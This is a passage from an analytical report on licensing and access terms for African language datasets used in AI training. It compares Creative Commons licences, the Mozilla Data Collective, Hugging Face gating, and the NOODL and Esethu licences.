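The researcher then needs one licence for the adapted dataset that satisfies all the originals:

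| Corpora combined into one adapted dataset | Licence for the result |
|---|---|
| CC BY and CC BY-SA | CC BY-SA |
| CC BY and CC BY-NC-SA | CC BY-NC-SA |
| CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA | None possible |
| All three | None possible |

A dataset adapted from both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA works can't satisfy both licences, because CC BY-SA requires a licence that lets people sell the result and CC BY-NC-SA requires one that forbids it. A library guide at the College of Charleston also describes two share-alike licences as incompatible when only one has an NC condition. CC BY doesn't cause this conflict because it doesn't dictate the licence of the result. The same conflict would apply to a published model, on the cautious reading that treats a model as an adaptation of its training data.

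The researcher can still merge all three datasets for their laboratory's own non-commercial research, because share-alike duties arise only on publication. They can also publish a program that merges the datasets on each user's computer, or ask GhanaNLP or Makerere for an exemption. Asking for exemptions is practical with two or three providers but not with fifty.

GhanaNLP's licence seems to conflict with Wikipedia's. Wikipedia's text is under CC BY-SA, and a translation is an adaptation, so translated passages should be released under CC BY-SA too. GhanaNLP released its translations under CC BY-NC-SA. Creative Commons uses almost this example, Wikipedia text remixed with NC material, to show what the licences do not allow. A single sentence may be too short or unoriginal for copyright to protect, in which case there is no breach. But Gyamfi and colleagues name their sources only for the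 corpora as a whole, so a user cannot pick out the sentences that came from Wikipedia.

*The People's Speech* (Galvez, Diamos and colleagues, 2021) is an English corpus of about 30,000 hours of transcribed recordings, all from the Internet Archive, for companies as well as researchers to train on. Its developers, who had legal advice, left out all NC material and any material whose licence forbids adaptations, because they thought that cutting up recordings to match the transcripts made a derivative work. They kept the 3,100 hours under CC BY-SA but offered them separately from the other 27,700, because some users had legal worries about training on share-alike data. They also published a file listing each work's author and licence, so that a company could filter out what it did not want.

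Leaving out the NC recordings did little harm in English because so much other data was available. Galvez and colleagues started with 51,890 hours of English under suitable terms, compared with 40 hours of Malay, the next largest language. In a language with only one or two corpora, a developer who rejects NC data may have nothing left to train on. GhanaNLP's Kusaal corpus is the first digital corpus in that language, so for now companies may train on Kusaal parallel text only if its terms allow it.

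### Missing and mistaken licences

Users often do not know which licence applies to a dataset. The best-known audit, by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, covered more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. It also found that low-resource languages were over-represented among the datasets closed to commercial use. The audit covered languages from all over the world, so its error rates are not specific to African datasets.

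The closest equivalent for Africa is the University of Pretoria's set of records on 249 language projects, which several pairs of students analysed in 2026. Kolobe and Monyebodi rated 60 projects, or 24%, as high risk and 45 as low risk, while Gordon and Madekufamba (2026) rated 37% as high risk. Both pairs rated a little under 60% as medium risk. Ngobeni and Hailu (2026) turned 38 legal details into a score from 0 to 8 and also found most projects at medium to high risk. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the boundary between medium and high risk evidently depends on the scoring rules. The broad finding that most projects are at medium to high risk is more reliable, since all three pairs reached it by different methods. Gordon and Madekufamba mention unclear copyright status, undocumented permissions and ambiguous licensing as common faults. None of the summaries gives the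 number of projects that use an NC term or state the wrong licence, and a project can score badly for poor paperwork without having infringed anything.

Users can find conflicting licence information for Masakhane's datasets. Okorie and Omino write in a law article that the MasakhaNER project released its output under CC BY 4.0, but Masakhane's Hugging Face page for the first version has listed the licence as "unknown". The African Institute for Mathematical Sciences (AIMS) lists the larger second version under CC BY 4.0 on its catalogue page, *MasakhaNER 2.0*. Okorie and Omino may be right about what the makers intended, and the licence field on Hugging Face may simply never have been filled in. But a company lawyer who checked only the Hugging Face page would still find no permission to use the data.

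Other Masakhane datasets have different terms. *mafand*, a set of translated news, is under CC BY-NC 4.0. The page for MasakhaNEWS, which sorts news articles by topic, lists the Academic Free License, which is mostly for software. Someone who assumed that everything from Masakhane was CC BY would wrongly treat *mafand* as free for commercial use.

### Whom the non-commercial term stops

Supporters of NC terms usually have large foreign companies in mind. In practice, the terms stop people who read licences and have no way round them, many of whom are local. The Accra start-up has to negotiate before it can sell anything built on the data, and it may have no lawyer. A Wikipedia editor working in Twi cannot copy passages from GhanaNLP's corpora into an article, because Wikipedia accepts only material that people may reuse commercially. A teacher at a fee-paying school may hesitate to use the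 data, because Creative Commons warns that not every educational use is non-commercial.

A large company may be able to ignore the NC term, because the licence's restrictions do not apply where an exception in national copyright law covers training. These exceptions differ between countries, as the JW300 case showed. An NC term could therefore hold back the start-up in Accra while a competitor in California trained on the same sentences for free. In September 2026 Creative Commons warned in its *CC License Guidance* that a more restrictive licence may limit reuse by people without preventing use by AI. It still recommends the most flexible licence that meets the provider's aims.

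Yet NC terms do stop some large users. The People's Speech team, which included engineers from NVIDIA and Intel, did not use the NC recordings. Meta also applies NC terms to its own work. It used CC BY-NC for NLLB-200, which translates between 200 languages, and for MMS, one of the speech models that Google's team trained further on WAXAL. A start-up may therefore build a paid product from the WAXAL recordings but not from MMS, even after training it on those recordings. Meta presumably uses the term because it expects it to have some effect.

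Many providers can't choose non-commercial or share-alike terms because funders often require CC BY or CC0, as Creative Commons notes in *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*, an account of talks with Marivate, Okorie, Omino and others. Creative Commons' own guide to sharing scientific data offers only those two options, as the education writer Stephen Downes observes. Google's funding of GhanaNLP shows that a funder, even a large technology company, can accept an NC licence.

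For a provider who is free to choose, the best argument for NC is probably that the terms can be relaxed later. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a group that starts with CC BY cannot later charge the companies that already have the data. A group that starts with NC can sell permission, or switch to CC BY when it no longer needs the income. This works only if the contributors agreed to these later uses at the beginning. Galvez and colleagues recall that Baidu, the Chinese technology company, tried in 2018 to publish 12,000 hours of English speech from 9,600 paid speakers. Its lawyers found that the speakers' agreement covered Baidu's own use but not public release. Asking thousands of people for new consent was not feasible, and Baidu never released the recordings.

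## Controlled access by registration, approval or contract

Under controlled access, the provider gives the files only to people who first do something, such as registering or paying. Providers often combine several such requirements. A non-commercial term limits what people may do with a dataset, but anyone can still download it.

| Gate | What the user does | What the provider gets |
|---|---|---|
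| Account | Registers a name and email address | A record of who downloaded what |
| Click-through terms | Ticks a box, or simply downloads | An argument that the user accepted the conditions |
| Approval | Explains who they are and what they plan to do | The chance to refuse |
| Signed agreement | Gets someone with authority to sign | A known organisation to hold responsible |
| Fee | Pays | Income |

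Access controls determine who can get the files, while the licence sets what they may do with them. A provider can restrict access to data under any licence, even CC0. Common Voice (2025) lists its Kalenjin recordings as CC0, but the same page forbids users to identify the speakers or reshare the files. For Kenyi, a Ugandan language, Common Voice treats downloading the data as agreement not to identify the speakers. Since October 2025, users have also needed an account.

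The promise about identity is compatible with CC0, which does not affect the speakers' privacy rights. CC0 allows sharing, so the ban on sharing can rest only on the contract that users accept when they register.

### Consortia and archives

Controlled access is much older than the argument over AI training. The University of Pennsylvania's Linguistic Data Consortium has licensed speech and text corpora to paying members since 1992, and it sells many of them individually to non-members. The European Language Resources Association, founded in 1995, does much the same in Europe, with different prices for members and non-members and for research and commercial use. Both developed to serve funded laboratories and companies. Membership of the American consortium has typically cost a university a few thousand dollars a year and a company about ten times as much, though some students get data free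 through scholarships.

Archives of endangered languages, by contrast, restrict access because a recording may contain a ritual, a family quarrel or the name of someone who has died. The Endangered Languages Archive, which began in London in 2002, let depositors open a recording to everyone, to registered users, or only to people they approved. Unlike most AI datasets, which have one access setting for everything, the archive let access vary by item, so a folk tale could be open while a healing ceremony from the same village stayed closed.

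Some repositories require very little of users. A line beside the download link for CatchWord's *African Speech Technology isiXhosa Speech Corpus*, in a South African repository, states that anyone who downloads the files accepts the licence conditions, but this does not show whether they have read them.

### The Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice offered its communities only one licence. They had been asking for other licences and for a way to publish recordings made elsewhere, according to Common Voice's summer 2025 forum post *Exciting news! Mozilla Data Collective*. Mozilla opened an early version of a second platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, in September 2025 and launched it officially that November. In May 2026 it became a separate British company. Mozilla Foundation (2026) has committed up to $10 million to it, and counted more than 190 organisations and 600 datasets in over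 300 languages at the time of the split. Much of that coverage probably still comes from Common Voice, which publishes each of its languages as a separate dataset.

Providers choose their own terms. In April 2026 the front page of the Mozilla Data Collective showed datasets under CC0, CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC BY-NC-SA and NOODL side by side. Providers can also write a licence of their own, or limit use by purpose, place or type of organisation, and some add bans of their own:

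- Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam*, a set of recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language, is under NOODL. Its page also forbids re-sharing, identifying the speakers and training a model to imitate their voices.
- Digital Divide Data's *Luhya 70-Hour Speech Dataset*, also from Kenya, rules out surveillance and biometric identification, and allows re-sharing only with written permission.

To get a dataset, a user first opens an account, preferably with an organisation's email address, and accepts the platform's terms, then accepts the provider's licence for that dataset. Since May 2026, a provider can also turn on Request to Access, which blocks the download until the provider has reviewed and approved the applicant and the intended use. The platform may ask for further documents for some datasets.

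The user therefore makes two agreements, one with the platform and one with the provider, and these are not always consistent. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Use* (2025), which predate the British company, forbid users to host a dataset elsewhere unless the provider's licence expressly permits it. An appendix, which applies on top of the licence, forbids redistribution with no such exception. So a user who downloads the platform's Chuvash recordings cannot be sure whether posting a copy is allowed, because their CC BY-SA licence permits it but the appendix seems to forbid it. An arbitrator might well decide that the licence prevails, but a careful user would have to ask.

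Unusually, the appendix also requires anyone who generates synthetic data or model outputs from a dataset to make sure that downstream users know a machine produced them. This applies even to CC0 recordings, which would come with no conditions on an ordinary download site.

Providers also take on duties under Mozilla Data Collective's *Data Provider Terms of Use* (2025). A provider promises that it holds the necessary rights and consents, and agrees to cover Mozilla's losses if that is false. It must also enforce its own licence. Mozilla may close the account of a user who breaks the rules, but it has no duty to watch for breaches or to act on the provider's behalf. If a company in California ignored the ban on voice cloning, for example, the people who made DhoNam would have to pursue the company themselves.

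The checks before listing look more useful to a small group. *Mozilla Data Collective seeks to build AI's data economy around trust* (SiliconANGLE, June 2026) reported that staff review every organisation and dataset, and reject copyrighted material if the uploader lacks the rights. The provider terms allow these checks but do not require them, so a provider cannot insist on them. Still, such a review would probably have caught JW300.

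A provider that stores its files on the platform grants Mozilla an exclusive hosting licence, which limits where else the data can be hosted, unless it opts out on the upload form. To opt out later, it has to write to Mozilla and wait for a reply. A group that also wants its recordings on Hugging Face, where most developers look first, could easily miss the opt-out. Larger organisations can negotiate. For example, Mozilla's agreement with GFOSS (2026), a Greek open-source organisation, leaves the hosting conditions for its datasets to a separate contract.

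### Setting a price

The provider sets the price and keeps all of it, and the buyer pays Mozilla's platform another 5%. If a provider charges $1,000, the buyer pays $1,050. Uploading is free, and so is downloading a dataset with no price. Because the fee is added to the price, the provider knows exactly what it will receive and the buyer can see what the platform charges. Deducting the fee from the provider's price, as brokers do, would split a given total in nearly the same way.

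Mozilla advertised these prices at the launch in November 2025. According to Pangeanic (2026), a Spanish language-data company that joined as a seller, paid datasets did not go live until 30 July 2026, for organisations that the platform had verified. Pangeanic had a profile by then but no datasets for sale. The other early sellers it names, including the translation-data company TAUS and the Indian data organisation Karya, are established businesses or social enterprises. Its list does not include volunteer groups like Masakhane. The money goes to the provider, who decides whether to share any of it with the speakers.

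### Gated datasets on Hugging Face

On Hugging Face, a dataset's owner can require users to log in, share their username and email address, and accept conditions that the owner writes. The owner can approve requests automatically or individually, and can withdraw access later. Any account holder can set this up in a few minutes, without first passing the kind of review that Mozilla describes.

On the page for the *Kikuyu Speech Dataset*, for example, visitors can read the description but must share their contact information and accept the conditions to see the files. The recordings come from African Next Voices, and someone else has adapted them in ways such as making a version with clips of 30 seconds or less. The contact details therefore go to the person who adapted the recordings, and the group that recorded the speakers does not learn who is using their voices unless that person passes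 the names on.

Mozilla's exclusive hosting rule and its bans on re-sharing make more sense in this light, because they let one provider see all the requests. But they also make it harder for developers to publish cleaned-up versions, which other people often need.

### What a gate adds to a licence

With a public licence, the provider usually does not know who has the data. Requiring an account gives the provider each user's name, or at least an email address. The Mozilla Data Collective's *Privacy Policy* also covers a record of what each user views, details of purchases, and a rough location that the company may infer from the user's internet address. Knowing who has the data could matter as much for consent as for money. Digital Divide Data told its Luhya speakers that they could withdraw at any time. If one does, the company can remove the recordings from its own copy, but it can ask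 other people to do the same only if it knows who they are.

A provider with an approval gate can also refuse people or bargain with them. In *Who Gets to Own the Data That Builds AI?* (Cullen, 2026), EM Lewis-Jong, founder of the Data Collective, says that dataset owners wanted different things in return for access. Some wanted large Western laboratories to pay. Others wanted to know a company's plans for the data, or wanted free use of the resulting model. A provider can ask for any of these before it releases the data, when its bargaining position is strongest.

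A gate also keeps users from missing extra bans, as they could with GhanaNLP's if they got the corpora somewhere else. Nobody can download DhoNam from the platform without first passing the page where the voice-cloning ban appears.

If Mozilla closes an account, the user must delete all copies, but this duty is "subject to the applicable End User License", meaning the provider's licence. CC BY and CC0 are irrevocable, so a suspended user could argue for keeping a copy of Common Voice. To be able to take data back, a provider needs a licence that ends when access ends, not just controlled access to permissively licensed data.

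### After the download

Once a user has a file, its protection depends on that user, because the platform's contract does not bind anyone who finds a leaked copy. Lewis-Jong accepts that legal terms, technical checks and community reports together do not eliminate the risk of bad actors. Older versions of Common Voice circulated under CC0 for years before the platform existed, so anyone who kept a copy can probably share it freely.

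The Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025) lists technical measures against misuse, including watermarking, user-specific tags and "data poisoning". A tag could show which account a leaked copy came from. Poisoning normally means altering data so that it damages any model trained on it. The announcement does not explain how a provider could do this without also harming honest users, and it does not make clear which measures are already in use.

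These controls help little once a model has been trained. The developer can delete the recordings and keep the model, and there is "no realistic way for individuals to remove their data from models", according to *Beyond Extraction*, an Open Source Initiative page about the Data Collective. So a Luhya speaker who withdraws can stop future training by users who cooperate, but probably can't undo past training.

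The provider could avoid the problem by keeping the files and running researchers' code on its own computers. Researchers would get back results, or a trained model that the provider had agreed to release. Hospitals and statistics offices have worked this way for years with sensitive records. But it takes computing power and staff, and the groups that build low-resource datasets are short of both.

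### What gates cost researchers

The clearest evidence that access controls disrupt use comes from Common Voice, because its data stayed free and its licence stayed CC0 while the access rules changed. For years developers could load its recordings from Hugging Face with a line of code. In April 2025, Hugging Face showed a figure of 40,900 next to version 17, apparently its downloads over a month. Mozilla has since emptied that repository. A later copy of the page, Mozilla Foundation's *common_voice_17_0*, still showed 3,126 downloads in a month, many of them presumably by old programs looking for files that had gone. Many users will have moved to the new platform, so the fall does not show that people stopped using Common Voice, but a lot of existing code must have stopped working.

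The harder problem is repeating old experiments. Each release of Common Voice adds recordings, so a researcher who wants to check a published error rate needs the version that the original team used. According to the 2025 forum post, old versions would stay on the Common Voice website. A few months later, the Mozilla Foundation announced that the Data Collective was the only source and asked researchers who needed a particular version to get in touch. Getting an old version used to take a minute and now requires waiting for a reply to an email.

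There is less evidence on delay and refusal. The announcement of Request to Access sets no deadline for answers and gives no figures on response times or refusal rates. The documented cases in this field are mostly requests to owners of source text, such as the South African Broadcasting Corporation and the Jehovah's Witnesses, who were slow to answer or refused. Providers who set up an approval process to share their data should do better, since they expect requests. But a small group may stop answering when its grant runs out or its students graduate, and the approval requirement then unintentionally closes the dataset to everyone.

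The exclusive hosting rule adds to this risk. Mozilla reserves the right to discontinue the platform with or without notice. If it did so, the provider would still own its data and could publish it elsewhere, but only if someone were still around to do it. A CC BY dataset that three other sites have copied would remain available on those sites even if the original host closed and the provider did nothing.

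These restrictions burden poorer researchers more. Marivate and colleagues, who built Swivuriso, made this complaint about restricted datasets in general. One reason is fees like those of the two older consortia, which a laboratory in Pennsylvania can easily afford but which may exceed what a department in Kampala spends on data in a year. Other barriers are not financial. Users of the Data Collective must be at least 18 and declare that they are not subject to trade sanctions. A researcher acting for a sanctioned Iranian university could not truthfully accept the terms, although the platform hosts a corpus of more than 350,000 Persian news articles.

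Restricting access also means fewer people look for mistakes. Gatere (2026), in *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems*, checked the Kenyan part of African Next Voices before training on it. Of 117,564 Dholuo rows meant for training, 12,164 had no transcript and 11,159 were longer than the project's limit. In Kalenjin, the set meant for tuning a model contained recordings that also appeared in the final test, which makes a model look better than it is. These findings came from a user outside the project that collected the data, and anyone who builds on the recordings can use them.

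### The Kenyan models that stayed private

Gatere's models are harder to get than the data. Gatere adapted an open NVIDIA speech model to Kikuyu and Dholuo at C-elo Labs, using donated computing time and no outside research funding. The word error rates were about 43% for Kikuyu and 34% for Dholuo on the project's own test recordings. The trained models are in private repositories. Researchers can request access in writing, and Gatere will consider the licences of the data and the base model, a security review, and whether the documentation is ready.

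Gatere does not cite restrictive data terms as the reason the models are private, though they may have played some part. He treats access to the recordings as permission to do this research, not to pass on the recordings or anything made from them, and writes that the terms of the data and the base model govern release of the trained models. Commercial reasons would explain the decision equally well, because C-elo runs a live transcription service on the two models, and so would unfinished paperwork. The paper lists the data's access terms and the fact that the models are private as separate obstacles to independent reproduction, along with the cloud set-up and the lack of a fixed public test.

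The service controls access by keeping the model on the server. Users sign in, send audio and get text back. Someone could still try to imitate the model by sending many recordings and training on the output. Gatere also reports that the prototype required users to sign in to see the page that gave out the speech service's address, but the service itself did not check who was calling. A signed-in user could have shared the address with others.

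## NOODL and Esethu, licences whose terms depend on who the user is

Two recent African licences set different terms for different users. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) asks users in high-income countries to give something back before they use the data. It launched at a workshop in Dakar in September 2024, according to CIPIT's project page, *NOODL*. The Esethu licence followed in early 2025 and charges companies a fee unless they are African. Both try to answer the argument that uniform licences are inequitable, and they share an author, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria.

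### The Oshiwambo dataset

More than a million people speak Oshiwambo, mostly in northern Namibia and southern Angola, but very little of it is digital. In *Participatory Translations of Oshiwambo*, Nekoto, Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) report that one corpus supposedly in the language contained German, and another had only 70 sentences. They therefore ran a workshop of about eight days for eleven students and job-seekers. For each keyword, the participants agreed on how to use it, phoning a teacher or an elder if they could not, then competed to write the most sentences with it in two minutes. They wrote in Oshindonga, one of the two standardised dialects, and translated their own sentences into English.

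The workshop produced 5,419 sentence pairs for about N$40,000 (US$2,600), or roughly 48 US cents a pair, not counting months of earlier trials. Food, lodging and the venue took about two-thirds of the money, so the participants' cash pay was probably no more than a quarter. The pairs formed the largest parallel corpus in the language and worked well for training a translation system.

The group did not release it. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) write in *The Esethu Framework* that no African-centred licence existed that would benefit the people who made the data. Their account is only a sentence long but close to first-hand, because three people, including Nekoto, worked on both projects.

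CC BY-NC-SA already existed and would have kept out most companies, but Okorie and Marivate explained in April 2024 why African researchers felt that they had no real choice. Many of the people involved with a dataset wanted companies to be able to build products from it, which ruled out non-commercial terms and made share-alike unattractive. Even requiring credit could cause problems where the sources were private individuals. That left licences with no restrictions, which gave contributors no say and no return. Okorie and Marivate suggested that private groups could change the terms of existing open licences without waiting for new laws.

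NOODL appeared five months later. Okorie (2025) writes in *It's the NOODL License* that it grew out of long discussions with language researchers, funders and legal scholars. Okorie's co-author Omino complains that African developers end up "relegated to data collectors".

### NOODL's terms

Koros and Ogonjo (2025) summarise the licence section by section in CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. CIPIT, the Nairobi law centre that Omino heads, helped write the licence, so the summary comes from inside the project.

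In their summary, the licence defines a recipient as a person or organisation that is both a citizen and a resident of a developing country, though the term may extend to others. Read literally, this excludes both a Kenyan doctoral student living in Berlin and a German volunteer living in Kisumu. Companies are not citizens in the ordinary sense, so their location presumably determines whether they qualify.

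*NOODL* (Tarkowski, 2026), a report for the European think tank Open Future, says the licence treats as developing any country that the World Bank does not classify as high-income. Creative Commons used the same test in its Developing Nations licence, whose text is preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB as *cc-devnations-2.0*. That licence allowed free use in developing countries and granted no rights elsewhere. Creative Commons withdrew it in 2007, partly because few people used it. Unlike that licence, NOODL also offers terms to users in richer countries.

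Okorie and Omino describe the favoured group as users in or from "Africa and developing nations", but the income test alone would exclude a user in Seychelles, an African country that the World Bank classes as high-income.

Users in developing countries get royalty-free, irrevocable permission to use, change and share the data. Anyone who receives the data from them automatically gets permission on the same terms, and nobody may add restrictions when sharing it. The licence does not cover patents or trademarks. The provider agrees not to use its own privacy or publicity rights to obstruct permitted uses, but it cannot promise this for the speakers, who keep their own rights.

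Three conditions then apply:

- **Credit.** Anyone who shares the data must keep the names and copyright notices that the provider attached.
- **Share-alike.** A user in a developing country who shares an adapted version must use NOODL or a compatible licence with similar terms.
- **Benefit.** A user outside the developing countries must pay royalties or provide some other benefit before using the data or sharing an adapted version.

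The share-alike condition has a geographic limit that Creative Commons licences lack. Koros and Ogonjo write that users in developing countries may pass the data only to Africa and other developing countries, but also that anyone exporting it elsewhere must verify where the recipient is. The second statement implies that export is sometimes allowed. Either way, a group in Nairobi that corrects the transcripts in a NOODL corpus can't post its version on an ordinary download site, where nobody checks visitors' locations. The original provider may still do so, because its own licence does not bind it.

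Tarkowski explains that users under the licence owe whatever benefit the provider indicates, which can be infrastructure, training or joint development as well as money. Okorie and Omino add that a dataset's creators might work with the foreign user on the models or products built from it.

A user who breaks the terms loses permission, but regains it by fixing the breach within 30 days, much as under CC BY. The licence also ends for users in a country that becomes too rich to count as developing, but they have five years to comply before they become liable for infringement. Costa Rica lost its developing status in July 2025, so a Costa Rican user with a NOODL dataset at that time would have until 2030 to arrange a benefit.

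### Whether a local company may sell what it makes

People close to NOODL disagree about what it allows. The question matters most to a local company that wants to sell a product to speakers of the dataset's language. The table compares six accounts, including the terms on the page for DhoNam, a Dholuo speech corpus from Kenya and the first dataset under the licence.

| Account | May a Kenyan company sell its product in Kenya? | What do users in high-income countries owe? |
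|---|---|---|
| Tarkowski | Yes; the licence has no general limit on commercial use | The benefit that the provider indicates, before use |
| Okorie and Omino | No; it may sell only outside Africa and developing nations | Whatever benefit the community requires |
| Koros and Ogonjo | No, for the same reason | Royalties or benefits, before use |
| CIPIT's project page | Not addressed, but data must stay within developing nations | Royalties or benefits |
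| Abdulmumin and colleagues, for the Setswana corpus | Only after dealing with the dataset's creators | The same for commercial use; nothing specified for non-commercial research |
| Mozilla Data Collective's DhoNam page | Not addressed | Nothing fixed; they are "encouraged" to form partnerships |

Accounts of NOODL disagree about its terms. Okorie and Omino, who wrote the licence, state that local users "cannot sell products or outputs from the datasets to the members of their community". Tarkowski thanks both of them for their help but finds no such general rule among the enforceable provisions. Abdulmumin and colleagues, whose team includes Marivate, one of the licence's named authors, call NOODL a controlled-access licence that supports non-commercial research and refers commercial users to the creators. This sounds more like CC BY-NC with an invitation to negotiate.

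Tarkowski's account is probably the closest to the legal text, because he distinguishes between how people present the licence and what it makes enforceable. But a start-up would be unwise to rely on it, since the licence's drafters have published the opposite view, and a provider who learned about NOODL from them may share that view. A company planning to sell anything would be safer asking the provider for written confirmation first. Providers could make this unnecessary by publishing their own reading beside the download link.

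Okorie and Omino's version responds to an understandable worry that people will have to pay for products made from voices they gave for free. But a limit on local sales would mostly hurt the companies the licence is meant to help. Nearly all Dholuo speakers live in Kenya and Tanzania, so a Kisumu company that makes a Dholuo dictation app has hardly any customers in Europe. The app would have to be free at home, and someone else would have to pay for its upkeep. A foreign company that had provided the agreed benefit might still be allowed to sell in Kenya, because the limit appears only among the terms for users in developing countries.

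The DhoNam page lists help that the Dholuo community would welcome, such as language-learning apps, translation software, scholarships and support for projects that create jobs. But it encourages users in developed countries to provide this help without requiring them to. If the benefit owed is the one the provider indicates, a German university could argue that this provider has asked for nothing in particular. The page's ban on re-sharing also conflicts with NOODL, which allows users to share the data under NOODL's terms, so users have to decide which rule to follow.

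### The Esethu licence

Lelapa AI, a South African company, developed Esethu with the transcription firm Way With Words and others, and took ideas from NOODL and Māori data licences. Esethu's first dataset contains 10 hours of isiXhosa speech, read by eight paid speakers from a South African government magazine. Training Meta's MMS model on it reduced the word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%.

For research and other non-commercial purposes, the licence is CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 for users everywhere. For commercial purposes, a user must request access, sign a separate agreement with the data partner and, unless they are an African entity, pay a fee.

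This resembles GhanaNLP's dual licensing, with the price depending on where the buyer comes from. It avoids GhanaNLP's problem with added bans, because the commercial agreement only grants extra permissions and leaves the Creative Commons terms as they are. Esethu still leaves unclear what counts as non-commercial, so the charity translating health messages for a ministry would be as unsure about using these recordings as about using the Twi corpora.

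Rajab and colleagues write that the Esethu licence permits commercial use by African entities, but under the terms in their appendix the licensor only "may permit" it after a request. An African company must therefore ask before starting work, and it gets a free licence only if the data partner agrees. This is a bigger burden than NOODL places on the company in Tarkowski's reading. It is a smaller burden than NOODL imposes in Okorie and Omino's reading, because nothing in Esethu's published terms stops the company from selling to isiXhosa speakers.

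Rajab and colleagues found it hard to define "African" and settled on two tests. A business qualifies if it is registered in an African country and has its headquarters there. A business that operates outside Africa qualifies if its largest shareholding is African, so that Africans abroad can benefit too. The second test is unclear when, for example, a Ghanaian founder owns 30% of a London company and four British investors split the rest equally, because the largest single shareholder is African but British investors own most of the company.

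African start-ups often register a parent company in the US state of Delaware because foreign investors prefer it. Such a company fails the first test even if all its staff work in Lagos, and it may pass the second only until its next round of investment. The published terms do not cover a company that no longer counts as African after it has received the data for free. NOODL does have a rule for countries that change status.

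Esethu is more specific than NOODL about money. Rajab and colleagues publish extracts from the partners' agreement, which gives all proceeds from commercial use to one partner and requires it to spend them on producing more datasets in isiXhosa or, if both partners agree, another African language. They also project how quickly this income could expand the dataset, but they report no sales.

Under another clause, if the partners make a dataset together in future, each must take steps to ensure that it is original and that their contributions are "indivisible". This wording follows the usual copyright test for joint authorship. It presumably ensures that both partners own the whole dataset and neither can license a part of it alone.

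A buyer would still want to ask who owns the magazine's text. Rajab and colleagues treat its public availability as enough for copyright compliance, but publicly available text can still belong to someone, as the JW300 case showed. The risk here is probably small, because a government magazine meant for wide distribution is a much safer source than a religious publisher's website.

### Four users under both licences

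The two licences would treat the same users quite differently.

| User | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Nairobi start-up selling a voice app in Kenya | Owes no benefit, but accounts differ on whether it may sell at home | Must request a commercial licence, but pays no fee |
| German university doing unpaid research | Owes a benefit before use, on most accounts | Free under CC BY-NC-SA |
| Chinese laboratory building a paid product | Owes no benefit while China is below the high-income line | Must request a licence and pay |
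| US company with a Lagos subsidiary | The parent owes a benefit; the subsidiary probably does not | The parent pays; the subsidiary might qualify as African |

NOODL is stricter than Esethu for a German university. Its duty to provide a benefit applies to any use by someone in a high-income country, so a linguist in Leipzig who wants to study Dholuo vowels has to contact the provider first, as a company would. Under Esethu, the same linguist can download the recordings and start work. Abdulmumin and colleagues seem willing to let such a person use their Setswana tweets for non-commercial research, which suggests that some providers will apply the NOODL duty loosely. The benefit can also be modest, such as an offer to train a student from the community.

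The Chinese laboratory's position under NOODL depends on the World Bank's income classification, which is updated each July. In the July 2025 list, China was an upper-middle-income country, only about 2% below the high-income line. Tarkowski, writing in April 2026, criticises NOODL for charging American companies but not Chinese ones, although both countries have some of the largest AI developers. A laboratory should check the list in force when it takes the data. If China crosses the line, laboratories already using NOODL data will have a five-year grace period, so the difference in treatment would not end for them until the 2030s. Esethu treats China like any other country outside Africa, including the United States.

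The American company could obtain NOODL data through its Lagos subsidiary, which is a separate legal person in Nigeria, a country well below the high-income line. If the subsidiary then passed the recordings to headquarters in California, it would have to verify the recipient's location, and the parent would owe the benefit. The company might instead train a model in Lagos and send only the model to California. Accounts of NOODL do not settle whether the licence would apply to the model, a question that all licences raise.

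The subsidiary might also qualify under Esethu. It is registered in Nigeria and its own head office may well be in Lagos, which is all the first test literally requires. The tests do not exclude foreign-owned companies. But the subsidiary still has to request a commercial licence, so the data partner can ask who owns it and refuse. NOODL has no such check unless the provider adds its own approval step. Esethu's request requirement is more useful for catching this kind of arrangement than a better definition would be.

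### Objections and replies

Supporters of open data objected to NOODL from the start because they thought a licence meant to bring equity might restrict a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that NOODL is neither proprietary nor closed. It has standard public terms that require credit and share-alike, and only some users have extra duties. Whether it counts as "open" depends on the definition. The Open Definition, which many data projects follow, does not allow licences to discriminate against any person or group, as NOODL deliberately does.

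NOODL's practical drawbacks are clearest when people merge datasets. Anyone who adapts a NOODL corpus and a CC BY-SA corpus into one dataset would have to release it under both licences, which conflict. No published account lists a compatible licence. A researcher who wanted to build one adapted East African dataset from DhoNam and the share-alike material from MakerereNLP would need an exemption from one of the two licences. When a language has only a few corpora, an extra licence can make them harder to combine.

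The Oshiwambo case supports the other side. The people who made those sentences would release them only on terms they found acceptable, so a licence like NOODL could have made 5,419 more sentence pairs available to researchers. This defence works only where the provider would otherwise keep the data private, since NOODL makes the data less available if the provider would otherwise have chosen CC BY. The two sides mainly disagree about which situation is more common, and nobody seems to have counted how often each occurs.

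Critics also argue that nationality is a poor proxy for power. New Zealand is a high-income country, so Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster whose own licence was a forerunner of NOODL, would owe Dholuo speakers a benefit. But a Chinese company worth billions of dollars would owe nothing under the July 2025 list. Lelapa AI's researchers made a version of this point during the consultation on NOODL. They argued for a division between Africa and everywhere else, because the developing world has its own inequalities of power, and later wrote Esethu that way. Esethu would charge the Chinese company, but also a two-person start-up in Dhaka.

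Okorie and Omino accept that geography is only one possible basis for licence terms and that some datasets might need terms that depend on the sector. A test of company size would address the complaint about large technology companies more directly. Meta's licence for its Llama models, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A small provider can apply a country test more easily, because it doesn't have to investigate anyone's accounts. Adding a size limit to the country test would subject the largest Chinese companies to the stricter terms and could exempt Te Hiku Media from them, but the provider would then have two definitions to defend.

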